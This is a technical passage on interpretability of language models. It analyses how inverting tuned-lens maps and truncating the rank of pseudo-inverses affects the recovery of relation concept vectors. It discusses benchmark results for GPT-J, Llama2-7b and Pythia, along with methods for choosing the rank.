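Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, invert a map without discarding any singular values. They train one sparse autoencoder on the activations of all layers to see which features persist from one layer to the next. In one version, they first apply each layer's tuned-lens map to its activations, which makes the directions more similar across layers. They then use the inverse map to return the autoencoder's output to the original layer.

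The tuned lens stores its map as the identity plus a learned correction E, so the inverse is

h = (I + E)⁻¹(h′ − b)

where h′ is the autoencoder's output. Lawson and colleagues compute this inverse once per layer, before training starts.

A full inverse is safe here if E is small. For example, if E maps every vector to at most half its original length, the singular values of I + E all lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so the inverse can at most double an error. Training the lens with weight decay, a penalty on large entries, makes this more likely by pulling E towards zero. The transpose is also a reasonable substitute when E is small, because the inverse is about I − E, the transpose is I + Eᵀ, and both are close to the identity.

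A relation map's source and target are at different tokens, so the residual stream contributes no identity matrix, and the map's singular values can be close to zero.

The autoencoder results are an indirect check on the inverse. Lawson and colleagues measured the share of variance the autoencoder fails to reconstruct and how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

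| Model | Unexplained variance, plain | With tuned lens | Rise in loss, plain | With tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

With the lens, they compute the unexplained variance before applying the inverse, so a problem with the inverse would show up only in the loss. For Pythia-410m, the reconstruction improved slightly but the rise in loss doubled. The inverse may have amplified errors, or the errors may be in directions that affect the model's predictions more. The singular values of the lens maps would help distinguish these explanations. The loss figure for Pythia-160m is negative, which would mean the model predicts text better from reconstructed activations than from its own, so these numbers all warrant caution.

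A stable inverse can also be wrong. Training the tuned lens tends to leave E near zero in directions that hardly affect the output, so the map passes those directions through almost unchanged, even if the network suppresses or rotates them. For a suppressed direction, a Jacobian would have a small singular value, which indicates that the concept can't be recovered reliably, but the inverted lens map would return an ordinary-looking vector that mostly reflects the starting point and the penalty used in training.

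## How do rank, layer and training examples change the recovered vector?

A truncated pseudo-inverse W† recovers part of the concept vector along with some amplified error, and its rank r controls the balance between the two. The recovered vector also depends on which layers the map connects and which examples are used to compute the Jacobians.

### The trade-off in 50 dimensions

Suppose W has 50 channels and the i-th has singular value 1/i, so the gains run from 1 down to 0.02. The concept vector we want to recover has coefficient 1/i along the i-th input direction. W maps it to a target change with components 1/i², and we observe each component with an independent error of standard deviation 0.01.

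Dropping direction i loses its coefficient and adds 1/i² to the squared error. Keeping it multiplies the noise by i and adds (0.01i)². The expected squared error at rank r is therefore

Σ 1/i² over the dropped directions + Σ (0.01i)² over the kept ones

| Rank | Lost part of the concept | Amplified noise | Total error | Share of the target change a rank-r forward map misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
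| 1 | 0.6251 | 0.0001 | 0.625 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.1615 | 0.0055 | 0.167 | 0.18% |
| 10 | 0.0754 | 0.0385 | 0.114 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 0.0290 | 0.2870 | 0.316 | 0.003% |
| 50 | 0 | 4.2925 | 4.29 | 0% |

Returning a vector of zeros would give a squared error of 1.63, the squared length of the concept vector, and the full inverse does much worse than that. Ranks 9 and 10 tie for the lowest error, because at i = 10 the coefficient and the amplified noise are both 0.1.

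A direction is worth keeping if the concept's contribution to the target along it is larger than the noise. The best rank therefore depends on the noise as well as on W. Averaging four object activations instead of using one would halve the noise and raise the best rank to 14, but it wouldn't reduce errors in W.

If only the direction of the vector matters, a rank that is somewhat too high does less harm. The cosine similarity with the true concept vector is roughly 0.96 at rank 10, 0.91 at rank 20 and 0.52 at full rank.

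### Rank sweeps in GPT-J and Llama2-7b

Hernandez and colleagues found that in GPT-J, causality and faithfulness both improve at first as the rank rises. Beyond rank 256, causality declines while faithfulness stays level.

The last column of the table shows why faithfulness doesn't drop. Weak channels contribute almost nothing to the forward map's prediction, whether or not they are accurate, although they dominate the result of the inverse. In the example, a forward map of rank 5 already captures 99.8% of the target change.

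Chanin and colleagues swept the rank of the inverse for LRCs in Llama2-7b and found the best performance near rank 200, out of 4,096. Both of their scores, classification accuracy and causality, depend on the inverse, so the choice of rank can affect them, whereas it doesn't affect faithfulness.

In the GPT-J sweep, the edits get longer as the rank rises, so causality could fall simply because the edits become too large. But Chanin and colleagues scale every vector to the same length and their scores still fall at high ranks, so in their case, at least, the direction must be getting worse.

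They say that a rank of 200 discards over 95% of the weight matrix. It does discard that share of the directions, but probably a smaller share of the matrix's magnitude, measured by the sum of squared singular values. In the 50-dimensional example, rank 10 discards 80% of the directions but less than 5% of that sum.

Both models have activations with 4,096 entries, so the two results, 256 and 200, can't show how the best rank changes with the size of the network. Chanin and colleagues ran their sweeps with five training examples per map, then used rank 192 for a benchmark with 20. If more examples reduce the noise, the best rank for the benchmark could be higher.

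### A strong channel need not be a common direction

Truncating to a lower rank keeps the directions with the highest gain, which are not necessarily those where activations vary most. Ostrow and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to prove this for averaged Jacobians. In their example, only the first direction has an effect that does not average to zero, so the mean Jacobian has one non-zero singular value.

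The variance of the activations can be chosen independently of the Jacobians. If the variance is 0.01 along the first direction, which remains after the averaging, and 1 along the second, the first direction accounts for about 1% of the total variance. Swapping the two variances raises its share to about 99%.

The same applies when we invert a map to recover a concept. In the 50-dimensional example, the concept's coefficients happen to shrink with the singular values, so truncation works well. Suppose instead that the concept lies entirely along direction 30, with a coefficient of 1. It changes the target by 0.033, more than three times the noise, so we could recover it fairly well, but a cutoff at rank 10 would lose all of it.

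Averaging Jacobians can also even out the singular values. In the earlier example, each Jacobian had one strong channel, but their mean stretched both coordinates equally. Ostrow and colleagues show that the same happens in many dimensions if the directions are ranked in a random order in each Jacobian, so any ranking in the mean is due to chance. Jacobians from prompts about one relation are presumably much more alike, but truncation needs care when the average covers very different texts.

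### Rank of the map and dimension of the concept

Two results from 2026 suggest that a best rank near 200 does not mean that a relation occupies about 200 dimensions.

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained tuned-lens maps on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries. Each map is the identity plus a correction of rank at most r. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the maps' decoded predictions and the model's own, and how often the maps' top token matches that of an unrestricted lens, both averaged over 12 layers.

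| Rank of the correction | Divergence from the model | Same top token as the unrestricted lens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.799 | 57% |
| 32 | 0.696 | 66% |
| 64 | 0.600 | 70% |
| 128 | 0.574 | 75% |
| 384 | 0.539 | 79% |
| Unrestricted | 0.543 | 100% |

These are forward maps, and their accuracy levels off without declining, as faithfulness does in GPT-J. More surprisingly, when Pettyjohn and colleagues truncated the unrestricted lens's correction to rank 64 after training, the divergence at the final layer rose by 54%. The correction is not close to low rank, since its best rank-64 approximation contains only 59% of its squared size. But a lens trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the unrestricted one, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs.

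Truncation finds the low-rank matrix whose entries are closest to the original's. Unlike training, it ignores which activations occur and which errors affect the output, so the rank at which a truncated map works best can be much higher than the rank the task requires. Pettyjohn and colleagues did not invert their maps, so we don't know whether a map trained at low rank would also give better concept vectors.

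*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) more directly estimates the dimension of one concept, whether a model's answer is correct. It uses distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace in which swapping activations between two prompts changes the output as intended. The effect of swapping peaked at one to five dimensions and was weaker at 32 in four of the five models.

Steering along a learned direction also worked, moving the error rate from 0.61 to 0.52 across the strengths tried, while random directions moved it by less than one point. But *The Confidence Manifold* argues that successful steering shows only that a direction has an effect and does not limit how many dimensions the concept has. The same reasoning applies to an LRC, which is a single vector; r = 192 is the dimension of the space of vectors that W† can produce.

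### The LRC benchmark

Chanin and colleagues tested their vectors on the relations dataset from Hernandez and colleagues. They removed one-to-one relations, which left 39 relations with about 10,700 subject–object pairs, and then excluded the pairs the model answers incorrectly. They used half of each relation's subjects for training. The training prompts contained four solved examples and the test prompts contained none, so the test also measured whether the vectors work in a different kind of prompt.

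They compared LRCs with a linear support vector machine and with averaging the subject activations for each object. They also tried an LRC closer to the original LRE, using the final layer as the target and only the first token of the object. The table shows averages over relations and five random splits.

| Method | Llama2-7b accuracy | Llama2-7b causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
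| LRC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LRC, final layer and first token | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Averaging | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

LRCs clearly outperform the support vector machine on causality. Chanin and colleagues tested the difference separately for each split and found it significant in all ten cases, with gains of 10 to 16 percentage points in Llama2-7b and 13 to 17 in GPT-J.

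The gain in accuracy is less certain. It was significant in all five splits for Llama2-7b, but was judged not significant overall for GPT-J. The LRC was significantly more accurate in one GPT-J split (0.825 to 0.793, p = 0.007), the support vector machine was more accurate by the same margin in another (0.816 to 0.784, p = 0.008), and the differences in the other three were not significant.

However, these tests don't quite match the benchmark table, which weights every relation equally. The tests pool all subjects, so relations with hundreds of subjects dominate. On GPT-J, the average gain is six points in the table but only half a point in the pooled scores. On Llama2-7b, it falls from eight points to about three. The LRC's advantage must therefore come mostly from the smaller relations, where a classifier has few examples to learn from. That would make it useful when data are scarce, but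 not a better classifier in general.

### Source and target layers

LRC with the final layer as its target does as well as standard LRC in causality but worse in accuracy. This version changes both the target layer and the treatment of multi-token objects. To separate the two effects, Chanin and colleagues kept the source at layer 17 of Llama2-7b and moved the target from layer 18 to the final layer, 31. Earlier targets helped with both single-token and multi-token objects, but more with multi-token ones.

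Of the test objects that Llama2-7b gets right, 28% have more than one token, compared with 2% for GPT-J. This difference probably explains why an earlier target layer raises accuracy by seven points in Llama2-7b but only three in GPT-J.

The choice of source layer involves a trade-off between causality and accuracy. Chanin and colleagues varied the source layer from 10 to 21 in Llama2-7b, keeping the target at layer 22. Causality was highest for early source layers, while accuracy rose until layer 19. GPT-J showed the same pattern. Layer 17, which they used in the benchmark, is a compromise.

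They say accuracy is low in early layers because the network hasn't yet added much information to the subject's activation. For example, a city's activation can't be classified by country until the network has added information about the country.

The fall in causality is harder to explain, because editing every layer should keep later tokens from reading the original subject. The vector may fit best near the layer it comes from. Attention seems to read many facts about a subject in the middle layers, so a vector computed at layer 21 may point in slightly the wrong direction in those layers, where it matters most. If so, using a separate map to carry the vector back to each edited layer should reduce the trade-off. Chanin and colleagues suggest a similar approach that combines vectors learned at different layers.

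### An example with the same object

Computing the Jacobians at French cities to find a vector for "located in France" worked very badly when Chanin and colleagues tested it with one training example per map.

| The map's one training example | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same object as the concept | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Has a different object | 0.69 | 0.70 |

They say that they don't understand the result, and suspect that examples with other objects have a regularising effect. Their own formulas suggest a more specific explanation. Let s₁ and o₁ be the subject and object activations of the one training example, and J₁ its Jacobian. For an object with activation o, the earlier formula for a concept vector then becomes

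J₁†(o − o₁) + J₁†J₁s₁

The first term compares the object with the training example's object. The second term is the training example's subject, projected onto the directions that the inverse keeps.

If the same prompt supplies both o and o₁, the first term is zero. This happens whenever an object has only one training subject, which Chanin and colleagues say is common. The vector for "located in France" is then a filtered copy of the activation for one French city, such as Paris, so it also represents whatever else the network encodes about Paris. If the two prompts are about different French cities, the first term contains only the difference between two activations for France. If the example is a Japanese city, the first term contains the difference between France and Japan, which is what a classifier needs.

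A result from Rohweder and colleagues supports this explanation. One of their readouts multiplies the Jacobian by the difference between a person's activation and those of some reference people, and another multiplies it by the person's activation alone. They tested both on the native language of 61 French subjects and changed only the reference people. The Jacobians were also computed on these reference people. The first readout got worse as more of the reference people shared the subjects' language, while the second did not. So the harm comes from subtracting the activations of other French speakers, not from computing the Jacobians on them.

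This can't be the whole explanation, because averaging activations doesn't compare objects either and still reaches an accuracy of 0.70. But that average covers all of an object's training subjects, so much of what is particular to Paris cancels out. In the main benchmark, the 20 training examples are spread over a relation's objects, so the first term compares each object with roughly the relation's average.

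A single example with a different object achieves most of the benchmark's scores of 0.81 and 0.78. More examples help, but which examples are used can matter more than how many. Merullo and colleagues found that examples the model gets wrong can still be used to estimate the map for LREs. However, these examples can't supply the object activations for an LRC, because an activation from a wrong answer would represent the wrong object.

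### Choosing the rank

The most direct way to choose the rank r is to try several values on held-out subjects and keep the one whose edits succeed most often. This takes many runs of the model, and it favours vectors that change the output, which may not be the most accurate reconstructions of the concept. If the vector will be used as a classifier, accuracy is a better criterion than edit success.

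A cheaper option is to discard singular values below a threshold, which Hernandez and colleagues mention as an alternative to a fixed rank. The difficulty is where to put the threshold. A common rule is to keep a fixed share of the sum of squared singular values. In the 50-dimensional example, the usual shares give very different results:

| Share kept | Rank | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
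| 90% | 5 | 0.167 |
| 95% | 10 | 0.114 |
| 99% | 28 | 0.787 |

Keeping 95% happens to be ideal here, but it would not be with half the noise. The participation ratio isn't a reliable way to choose r either. It is only 2.4 for this matrix, so we can't choose r for the vision-language maps from their ratios of 12 to 107.

It would be better to compare signal and noise in each output direction. One can apply the map to new subjects, measure its errors along each direction, and drop the directions where the errors are larger than the variation between the activations of different objects. This requires recorded activations but no edits.

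Another way to choose the rank is to cut where the singular values drop sharply, because a large gap makes the retained directions reliable. Ostrow and colleagues use a standard result that quantifies this. If the error in W has size e (its largest singular value) and the gap after the r-th singular value is g > e, the sine of the angle between the estimated and true retained subspaces is at most e/(g − e). With e = 0.005 in the example, the subspace is off by at most 0.6 degrees at rank 1 and about 10 degrees at rank 5. Rank 10 gives the lowest error, but the bound there exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

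The singular values of real Jacobians may have no gap at which to set the rank. Ostrow and colleagues fitted power laws to the singular values of Jacobians from four language models, and a power law declines smoothly. Without a gap, the individual directions around rank 200 are poorly determined, but neighbouring directions have almost equal gains, so it makes little difference which of them the cutoff excludes.

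Whatever the method, choosing r on the same subjects used for the final score inflates that score. The inflation is largest when researchers tune separately for each relation and the relation has few subjects. For example, only about 16 countries count towards GPT-J's score for capitals. Suppose 36 settings all have a true success rate of 75%. If their errors were independent, the best setting would score about 95% on 16 subjects, but only about 78% on 1,000. In practice, many errors overlap across settings, so the actual inflation is smaller.

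For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues chose among 36 combinations of layer and slope correction using the same subjects they scored, and they call the result an in-sample estimate. The average causality of 81% from Hernandez and colleagues also uses the best settings for each relation. Averaging over 24 random draws of training examples doesn't remove this problem, because the draws for a small relation share many test subjects.

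Chanin and colleagues describe only a training half and a test half, so they probably chose their settings on test data too. This should inflate their scores only slightly, because they used one rank, one pair of layers and one edit size for all relations in a model, and they tested Llama2-7b on more than 3,300 subjects. For a relation with too few subjects to set any aside for validation, one could similarly choose r on other relations.
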